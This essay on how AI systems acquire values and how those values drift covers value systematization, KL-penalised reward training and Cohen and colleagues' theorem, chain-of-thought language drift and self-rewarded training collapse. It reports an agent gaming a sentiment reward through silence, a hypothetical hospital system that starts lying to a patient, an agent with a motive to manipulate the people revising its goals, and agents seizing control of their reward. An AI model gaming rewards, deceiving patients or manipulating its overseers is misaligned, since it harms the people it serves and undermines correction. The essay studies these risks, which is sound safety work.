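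The blogger prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems to reason by different rules, such as giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, then put the moral questions to the systems that use those rules. In the example about lying, this would mean choosing $c$ by its success in physics or forecasting.

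Shulman's plan is a serious answer to the lack of feedback, but the penalty for exceptions that works best in physics may be wrong for moral rules about promises. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning in checkable fields might not carry over to morality, and that a system might also need to start with the right moral intuitions. The ladder is more exposed to Wei Dai's worry about persuasion, because every generation learns to satisfy judges less capable than itself.

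### Many values recast as a few

A system that extends its concepts one case at a time may end up with a long list of awkward exceptions. If it tried to simplify them, it might go through what Ngo (2023) calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

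Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people, and come to see most of them as ways of increasing welfare. He describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (keeping the values one already has). Simplicity is useful because separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and a single broad value usually does.

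The drawback is that a value can survive in name but stop constraining behavior. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. The same could happen to a hospital system that values telling patients the truth, keeping their secrets and respecting their choices. Suppose all three nearly always leave patients better off, so the system recasts them as parts of one value, patients' welfare. Its answers to thousands of ordinary questions stay the same. Then a man asks about his scan on the day before his daughter's wedding. The news is bad, and nothing can be done about it until Monday. When honesty was a separate value, the system would have told him the truth even if a lie would make him feel better. Now it compares his weekend with and without the news,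 and tells him that the results aren't back yet.

Systematization can also go well, for instance if a system recasts human morality and cooperation with other AIs as benevolence towards everyone. Ngo worries more that curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could merge into a desire for power.

He calls the idea speculative and gives reasons to doubt that AI systems must follow this path. People systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food. Artificial networks are less limited in size and data than human brains, so they may have less need to simplify. A system about as conservative as a person would be reluctant to let its values change drastically. Training can also narrow a system's values. For example, if money is the only resource available during training, a desire for resources in general may shrink to a desire for money.

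A reader asked why a mind with several values would replace them with one general value, when it could use the general value as a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo answered that the originals leave too much undecided, including what counts as lying, and that a capable mind would notice this and try to fix it. But another reader pointed out that the mind could do so by adding exceptions, as chess experts refine their rules with experience. Whether a system replaces its values or adds exceptions depends on something like $c$, how far training favours simple values over existing ones. Ngo says that researchers still lack a good way to measure this.

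### What models treat as important

It is easier to measure whether models and people consider the same things important. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, did this with summaries, because a short summary has to leave things out. They had 13 models write summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words for medical trial abstracts, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts. For each kind of text they drew up 10 to 21 questions, such as what treatment a trial tested, and measured how much of the answer each summary kept. They also asked the models and 18 people with experience in these fields to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

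| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' summaries, between repeated runs | 0.98 |
| Models' ratings, between repeated runs | 0.45 |
| Models' ratings and their own summaries | 0.33 |
| Models' ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 |
| Models' summaries and experts' ratings | 0.24 |
| Randomly selected text and experts' ratings | 0.22 |
| Experts with one another | 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the field |

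The models had very stable priorities, but asking the models was a poor way to discover them. Three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of 5. Models rated the results 4.0, but the space they gave the results in summaries was equivalent to a rating of only 2.5. In astrophysics, the models' summaries gave a study's wider context much more weight than the experts thought it deserved.

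The weak match with people is harder to interpret. Experts often disagreed with one another, and what they rate as important may differ from what they would put in a summary. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest. But the match was weak even for the texts on which experts agreed most, and on average the models' summaries did barely better than randomly selected text.

### Comparisons on moral questions

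Comparisons of moral verdicts are less reliable than they look. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

Two studies provide tentative evidence of something similar. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of American adults. Most of the models gave more weight than the public to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise, and the more capable models differed more from the public. These results are preliminary because the sample is small. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning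 made their answers more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but sometimes moved the answers further from human norms. A tendency for reasoning to favour simple principles over inherited intuitions could explain this, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Other researchers look at the considerations behind a verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) provides 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 human-written criteria for analyzing them well. Models' open-ended answers met only about 60–75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers who wrote the criteria were listing considerations while the models were writing essays. When they asked models to list criteria too, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' criteria on 100 cases.

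Four much smaller models scored 81.2–86.2%, and one with 8 billion parameters beat one of the leading models. Either listing moral considerations is easy or the automatic judge is too lenient, so the test reveals little about finer judgment. The remaining differences are more informative. Zhu and Lazar chose 100 cases that seemed to have many considerations found only in the human lists, and compared those lists with lists from 11 models. These are some of the counts, summed across all the models.

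| Type of consideration | Only in the human list | Only in the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| All types | 2,542 | 5,748 |

Consequences made up 36% of the items that only the philosophers listed and 15% of those that only the models listed. Much of what the models added was about how to write a good answer, such as presenting the dilemma fairly and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as moral content. But the models also listed deception and dignity more often than the philosophers did.

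Zhu and Lazar then had one model rewrite the 44% of human criteria that it judged too specific, and a second model check the changes. The average score for the original essays rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. They take this as evidence that the wording of the criteria had held the scores down. That is probably part of the explanation, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and the specific versions may have contained the judgment that mattered.

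A list of considerations also doesn't show what guides a model's decisions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a possible sign of this. It classified models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning and found that each model's profile was almost identical across six very different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies with the case.

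The experiment closest to the widower's case is in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). It scored models and people without special training in ethics on five skills, including noticing morally relevant features, weighing them, and recognising when information is missing. On standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better, and GPT-4o beat the human participants on four of the five skills. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and didn't use morally loaded words to point them out. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a particularly sharp drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify the relevant features. Newer models may do better. But the writer of a standard dilemma has already decided much of what matters, while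 a system that reads two years of a patient's messages has to decide that itself.

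## What reward training does to an imitator

Developers hope reward training will make a model more capable, while a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator keeps it behaving roughly as people would. If this worked reliably, a model could gain ability without losing the values it absorbed from human writing.

### The penalty for leaving the imitator

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

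Write $q(y)$ for the probability that the imitator gives to an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the probability after reward training, and $r(y)$ for the score. In simplified form, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the known solution to this problem:

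$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

Reward training multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's score. Suppose the imitator gives an answer one time in 1,000, and that answer scores 1 while all the others score 0. Its probability rises to 0.7% with $\beta=0.5$ and to 96% with $\beta=0.1$. An answer that has zero probability under the imitator stays at zero, whatever its score.

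The penalty uses the divergence from the trained model to the imitator, the opposite direction from the imitation loss. This divergence is large when the trained model does things the imitator would hardly ever do, which is the behaviour a safety measure should penalise most. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that training with an ordinary reward model that sometimes overrates unfamiliar answers gives much better results with the penalty than without it. In the same experiments, the penalty also excludes some good behaviour that is very different from the imitator's.

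### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from the imitator, but developers trust the behaviour of the people being imitated. Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to those people.

Suppose a doctor never deletes a patient's record, and a system trained to imitate her deletes one in every 200 cases. The divergence from doctor to imitator is $-\log 0.995$, or about 0.005, so the imitation is very good. If reward training then leaves the system unchanged, the penalty is zero, but the divergence from the trained system to the doctor is infinite because the system sometimes deletes a record, which she never does.

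The divergence is infinite, but the system still deletes only one record in 200 cases. The example shows that two small divergences place no limit on the third. Cohen and colleagues needed a stronger result, Theorem 1, to show how much damage an optimiser could do through this gap.

They study Solomonoff induction, the ideal imitator that considers every possible program. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ and loses weight when it predicts badly. Each program contributes to the imitator's predictions in proportion to its weight.

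1. Take any program that has predicted the doctor well so far.
2. Pick an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the hospital's ten-millionth patient. Add an instruction to the program: once this happens, do whatever earns nearly the most reward.
3. The instruction makes the program $\Delta$ bits longer. Those bits describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a way of searching for actions. The modified program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
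4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between them.
5. Every program has a modified version like this. Together, the modified versions hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and when the ten-millionth patient arrives they all predict reward-seeking.

Write $\pi^*$ for the reward-seeking behaviour and $a$ for a sequence of actions after the event. The imitator's probability $q(a)$ is then at least $2^{-\Delta}\pi^*(a)$, which gives

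$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\,q)=\sum_a\pi^*(a)\log_2\frac{\pi^*(a)}{q(a)}\;\le\;\sum_a\pi^*(a)\log_2 2^{\Delta}=\Delta\ \text{bits}.$$

An optimiser can therefore switch to seeking reward for a total penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, even if the doctor would never behave that way. The imitator isn't making a mistake, because it has no evidence about what she does after the ten-millionth patient and so can't rule out a simple change in her behaviour. Similarly, the 1,000 incident reviews contained no evidence about harmless breaches of the rules.

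Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 bits. The imitator on its own would then switch about once in a million times, too rarely for testers to see. Averaged over the next 1,000 steps, 20 bits is 0.02 bits per step, and over a million steps it is 0.00002. A developer watching the divergence per step would notice almost nothing. The penalty formula uses natural logarithms, so 20 bits becomes about 13.9 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the switch reduces reward by 1.4 points, once. If it earns an extra 0.01 points per step, it makes up for that penalty after 140 steps. A real program that searches for good actions would need far more than 20 bits, but the penalty would still apply only once.

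More training data helps little. It covers more of the simple events, so the next new one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Reaching the next round number, for example, is a new event that is still simple to describe. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even enormous datasets don't contain. An optimiser can also imitate people until a new event occurs, saving its whole allowance for that moment.

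Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any event. Limiting this distance would let an optimiser raise the probability of reward-maximising actions even if it were compared with the doctor herself rather than an imitator. They propose keeping the KL penalty and replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

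The theorem shows only that the penalty would not prevent reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is dangerous only if the reward differs from what the designers want, the behaviour that earns the most reward is harmful, and the system is capable enough to find that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think all three conditions are plausible for advanced agents, which might earn the most reward by taking control of it themselves. They acknowledge that no real system performs Solomonoff induction.

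### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model would behave similarly by using rewards to train an agent built on Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only by imitation. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1.

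The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent never learned anything. The agent therefore had a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silent exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

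An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour that Mixtral produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from people than from the model that imitates them. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare transcripts, it picked plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%.

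They then doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence allowance the same, which halved the allowance per token. Silence remained about as common with a total allowance of 10 nats and became more common with 20. This agrees with the theory, in which the total divergence matters and the average per token is misleading.

One part of the theory remains untested. Theorem 1 relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple to describe because a short program can specify reward maximisation, but silence is simple for an unrelated reason, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The agent also didn't wait for a new kind of event, and an experiment with one base model cannot show whether more training data would have helped. The experiment does support the middle of the argument, that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that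 reward training can find this behaviour and make it the norm.

### Drift in the language of reasoning

Much reward training scores only the final answer, so the chain of thought before it is free to change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small Llama model, which was asked how much it costs to have a dog groomed if the groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. After reward training, the model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount from the cost of the dog, and correctly answered $70. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model took $30 off the groomer's price.

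Sullivan and Koller call this language drift. For each prompt $x$, let $P(\cdot\mid x)$ be the probabilities with which people would write each combination of reasoning and answer. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that reward training places no upper limit on drift. A model could give the most likely correct answer every time, after whichever chain of thought people would be least likely to write. Moving any other model towards this one never lowers the expected reward, but makes the drift grow without limit. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because the loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and the example texts are a fixed distance from ordinary human writing. That limit need not be small, and they accept that a particular fine-tuned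 model may drift more than a particular reward-trained one.

Sullivan and Koller's most striking claim is that developers may be unable to keep chains of thought readable without losing performance. They base this on a proof that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher expected reward. The argument depends heavily on how drift is defined. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do, except that it makes their mistakes only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 1.1 nats. At one mistake in a trillion the drift is 2.4 nats, and a model that never makes a mistake has infinite drift, although every line it writes is one that a person might have written. Sullivan and Koller recognise that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people can't solve, human reasoning followed by a correct answer would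 no longer mean what it used to. That is a fair point about the hardest problems, but the theorem doesn't show how much performance a model would lose on other problems by keeping its chain of thought readable.

Their proof also leaves out the KL penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the solution given earlier lowers the imitator's probability for any text by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so a model that reached it could have at most $1/\beta$ nats more drift than the imitator. This limit is 10 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is a real constraint on a long chain of thought, but it rises to 1,000 nats when $\beta$ is 0.001, which is hardly a constraint.

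Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs for each model and method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other models to guess the answer it was leading to, without showing them the question. A negative number in the last column means that the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow than the fine-tuned model's.

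| Model | Solved before training | Solved after fine-tuning | Solved after reward training | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 |

Drift appeared in Llama and Gemma, the two models that could hardly do the task beforehand. The differences persisted when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of what it learned in training was to stop after answering instead of inventing another question. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. Reward-trained runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also had more trouble following one another than fine-tuned runs did, so another run of the same model may not make a good interpreter.

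The experiment covers only three models and one dataset, so something else about Qwen could explain the difference. No experiment tests the trade-off either, and the two models that drifted did worse than their fine-tuned versions, so the drift brought no visible benefit. Larger systems provide some support for the trade-off. Sullivan and Koller cite a report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reward-trained model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but lowered performance.

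Chains of thought are one of the few places where a person can see what a model considered. If "the dog" can come to mean the grooming, words such as "harm" or "consent" could also change meaning while the answers still look right, though no one has measured whether this happens.

### When the model marks its own work

Reward training needs a score, but many questions have no answer key. Developers have therefore tried letting the model supply its own standard of correctness. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Other methods reward the model for confidence, which means concentrating its probability on a few tokens. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) points out that both kinds of reward reinforce what the model already prefers.

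Rewards based on majority vote work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters by rewarding it for agreeing with the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. Its peak accuracy on new competition problems was about double the starting model's. On two of the three training sets, this matched training with the true answers.

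On the third set, 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training with true answers kept improving it. The self-awarded reward rose suddenly as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. All 32 attempts then agreed, so they all received the full reward. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 throughout.

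The formula for penalised reward training explains much of this. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1, one full round of training raises its probability to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various others 25% of the time. If training rewards the most common answer, with $\beta=1$, the wrong answer rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, by which point the right answer has fallen to 4%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong.

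That calculation measures the penalty in each round from the model at the start of that round. *SIMIT* (2026) notes that if the penalty is always measured from the original model instead, repeating the training changes nothing after the first full round. The wrong answer stays at 64% and the right one at 21%, so the vote still suppresses a correct minority, but the damage doesn't accumulate. A weak penalty gives little protection, though. With $\beta=0.001$, the first round alone would make the majority answer practically certain.

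He and colleagues tested five rewards of this kind on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once the model has written it several times.

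They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, it became more confident in the answer it had initially preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A model's correct answers are often outvoted by its wrong ones. *TRUER* (2026) reports that the right answer appears among 32 attempts more often than the vote selects it.

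The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. It even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority votes were wrong. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally, and that becoming more decisive helps on other problems where its first preference is right.

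Earlier imitation affects how well a weak reward works. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed to improve on new problems when they trained it with very few problems, with wrong answer keys, or with its own votes as the reward. After supervised fine-tuning on full reasoning traces, it improved in all three settings. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not help in this way. The models that did well in reward training were those whose written steps already supported their answers beforehand. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another remedy, which makes collapse less likely by taking the reward from a source other than the current version of the model.

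These experiments are about mathematics, where researchers have the true answers and can see accuracy begin to fall. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when performance on it peaks. There may be no such set for a moral question. Suppose the hospital system generates 32 responses about the reminder concerning the widower's wife. In 20, the conclusion is that the message is fine, and the other 12 include the point that no daughter could test hundreds of drafts. Training by majority vote would gradually eliminate the minority response while the system's reported confidence grew.

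### Correct reasoning that nobody demonstrated

Imitation cannot favor a correct argument that nobody has written over a mistaken one that thousands of people have written. A reward can do this whenever checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues give the example of formal mathematics, where a proof may take a person years to discover but Lean can check it in seconds. Tests can also check a program, and arithmetic can check a solution to a number puzzle. Such a checker does not become less reliable as the model improves, whereas a vote among the model's own answers changes with the model.

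This is the strongest case for reward training. The program that learned Atari games from random moves is an extreme example, since it had no demonstrator. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Qwen scored 63% after fine-tuning on written solutions, almost the same as before, and 79% after reward training. Llama and Gemma did better with written solutions than with reward training, probably because they seldom succeeded, so there was little for a reward to strengthen. That fits the finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that reward training adds ability only just beyond the range of earlier training.

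It is uncertain how much of the improvement is new ability. Rahman and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on only eight problems, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.7 percentage points before the training reward levelled off. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so the model presumably had most of that ability already. But an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use, so making it reliable is a real gain even if the imitator could in principle have produced every step.

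A model can sometimes do the checking itself. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether their own solutions worked. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model started to exploit its own leniency, but they recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. Although the model marked its own work, arithmetic determined whether a solution was correct.

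Reward training could help with values in a similar way, by strengthening a consideration that no demonstrator had written down. If one attempt in 1,000 mentioned the hundreds of drafts behind the widower's reminder, a good enough reward could make the system notice such things every time. No program can check whether that consideration is important, so the score would depend on human judgment. This again raises Wei Dai's worry that a system can learn to persuade its judges rather than find what matters.

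## What value drift is and how it is measured

Value drift is an unintended change in what a system values or how it applies those values. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Value Drift* uses the term for people as well as machines. One case it includes is an AI system that comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns.

Nobody can observe a value directly, only behaviour, and behaviour changes for many reasons. Suppose that in January the hospital's reminder system never mentions the widower's wife, and by June it mentions her every week. Any of these could be the cause:

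- The system's goal has changed. It used to care about patients' trust as well as their health, and now it cares only about how many pills they take.
- The goal is the same, but the system applies it differently. It still avoids manipulation, but it no longer counts true and kindly messages as manipulative.
- Neither has changed. Somebody edited the system's instructions, and it is following them.

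Editing the system's instructions could produce the same log of messages, but that would not be value drift. If the goal had changed, the system would probably behave differently in other work too, for instance by pressing patients to accept appointments they don't want. If only its concept of manipulation had changed, nearly all its answers would stay the same, and the ones that differed would mostly concern borderline messages. If the instructions were responsible, restoring the January version would bring back the earlier behaviour.

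These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. When value systematization turns honesty into a mere means to welfare, the goal changes but most answers stay the same. Language drift changes the wording of a chain of thought and may not affect the goal.

A summary figure can change substantially because the mix of cases has changed, even if the system has not. Suppose a system chooses the gentlest wording for 90% of easy patients and 40% of difficult ones. If 80% of its patients are easy, it uses that wording 80% of the time. If the share of easy patients falls to half, the figure drops to 65%, although the system treats each kind of patient as before.

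Measuring drift requires a baseline, with the same questions and settings on both sides of the comparison. The baseline can be an earlier version of the system, the goal someone assigned to it, or a second version trained the same way but without the suspect material. None of these baselines necessarily reflects the right values.

### Drift and learning

A doctor who stops ordering bed rest for back pain after reading the trials has not drifted, because she still wants her patients to recover and has learned that something else works better. But people do not keep their values sorted into means and ends, which makes it hard to apply the rule some people would use, that new facts can change the means but should never change what someone ultimately wants. Fairness and company, for example, may have helped our ancestors survive, but people want them for their own sake. A change in ends can also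 be welcome, as when a man cares less about winning after an anger-management course.

A better test is probably whether there is a good reason for a change, one that people would accept on reflection. But each generation might approve of the next small change, while the first would be horrified by the result of a hundred such changes. Values can move any distance if only the people alive at each step have a say, but if only the first generation does, later generations can't outgrow its prejudices.

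AI complicates this further, because a system that follows people's values can also influence them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related conflict in agents that learn their values as they go. Such an agent has a motive to manipulate the learning, because its current values may favour a different outcome than the learning would produce. For example, a medication reminder system whose goal is based on pill counts has a reason to influence an ethics committee that it predicts will revise that goal next month.

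### Thinking for ten thousand years

Some proposals for safe AI leave the hardest decisions to an idealised person, for instance by asking what she would conclude about morality after thinking for ten thousand years. Thinking about morality for that long gives her plenty of opportunity to change her own values. Any safe design takes a lot of thought, but solving a specific problem mostly does not give her that opportunity.

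It would be much safer to ask ten copies of her to spend a week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. A week leaves little time for drift, working on theorems does little to encourage it, and other people can check a proof. For requests between these extremes, the risk depends on how long the thinking lasts, what it is about, and how much of the output people have to take on trust.

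To see why length matters, suppose that each year she permanently reversed one in 1,000 of the original moral judgments she still held. She would keep about 90% of her original judgments after a century, 37% after a thousand years, and 0.005% after ten thousand. Real reflection isn't random, and some reversals would be improvements, but an outside observer couldn't tell which.

One reply is that she could spend the first few years working out how to prevent drift, but this assumes she would succeed with only the resources she took in with her. Ordinary researchers get feedback from colleagues, rival institutions and the surrounding culture. Few people would trust a plan to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, yet a simulation that does much the same can seem reasonable. A more modest proposal is to simulate a town of a few hundred people, including the researchers'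 friends and families, for about five years. This would address the loneliness but only partly address the isolation. Supporters of such retreats also argue, reasonably, that ordinary life alongside advanced AI may soon change people's values at least as much.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a doubt about reflection that would remain even in a good environment. Someone who believes that ethics is only whatever she means by it could still be led to something different by her preferred process of reflection, even if that process began with becoming smarter and working out how best to reflect. An AI system that reasons alone for a long time has the same problem, because its earlier conclusions affect which later arguments it accepts.

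### How reinforcement shifts the balance

Reward can change values much faster than reflection can. Shard theory treats values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. In this theory, value drift occurs when rewards substantially change the relative influence of the shards active in everyday life. Cocaine, for example, produces such a large reward that the desire for it becomes strong in an unusually wide range of situations.

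Drift can also be gradual and partly self-inflicted. Suppose an atheist is dating a religious man and develops a strong desire to please him. She would reject a plan to convert just to please him, because it conflicts with her other values. The desire instead leads her to take smaller steps that she can justify with reasons such as "church is interesting" and "I can always leave", and she may eventually convert without ever having decided to.

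A critic of this story pointed out that all the shards use the same model of the world, so a prediction that she will convert should be as available to her atheism as to her wish to please him. The usual answer is that some planning is unconscious and isn't checked against all her values. Even supporters admit that they don't fully understand how this would work.

Shard theory also implies that the effect of a reward depends on what the learner was thinking when the reward arrived. In principle, a woman whose kidnapper stimulated her brain's reward circuits could protect her values by imagining vividly enough that she was saving a puppy, and might even become kinder. People probably can't do this, but an AI system might be able to. It would have to ignore its real surroundings each time, which is practical only if harmful rewards are rare and predictable.

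Existing values can offer some protection against value drift. *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience rewards the habit, but it also reveals consequences that a stronger existing value opposes, so the person ends up disposed against doing it again. This works because reinforcement is usually gradual, and only if the existing value is strong enough.

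*Value drift threat models* explains why one good value may not be enough. It describes a hypothetical AI system with a thousand shards, one of which happens to match human values exactly. Training on a score would still have shaped how the shards fit together, because they had to raise the score as a group.

### Values fixed too early

A system whose values could never drift would keep any mistakes in them. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes a trade-off between aligning AI to a fixed set of values, which may lock in a wrong morality, and letting everything evolve, in which case the AI may drift away from anything people would recognise as moral. The paper proposes preserving a few fundamental principles and a way of correcting everything else. Choosing those principles is the hard part, because any mistake in them would be preserved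 too.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed description of values for millions or even billions of years. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Keeping an institution motivated to act on those values is a separate problem. A system that keeps learning may also change how it applies a word like "manipulation", even if the written description stays the same.

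### Stances during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when values appear in models during training. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Their questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They kept prompts that call for a judgment rather than a fact, rewrote statements as questions, and chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion.

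At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), they sampled five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o then assigned each answer a probability of supporting, opposing or being neutral towards the topic. A manual check of 100 answers agreed with its classifications. With $\theta$ for the model, $T$ for the topic and $s$ for the stance, the model's value on a topic is the average

$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big],$$

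over questions $x$ and answers $y$. Drift magnitude between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

$$M_s=v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s-v_{\theta,t}(T)_s.$$

Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

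Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers, and that Alpaca passed on the agreeable tone common in synthetic data. Imitation can therefore set a model's apparent values early, without anyone choosing them. But some of the change may be in behaviour rather than values, because a base model is only starting to learn to answer as an assistant.

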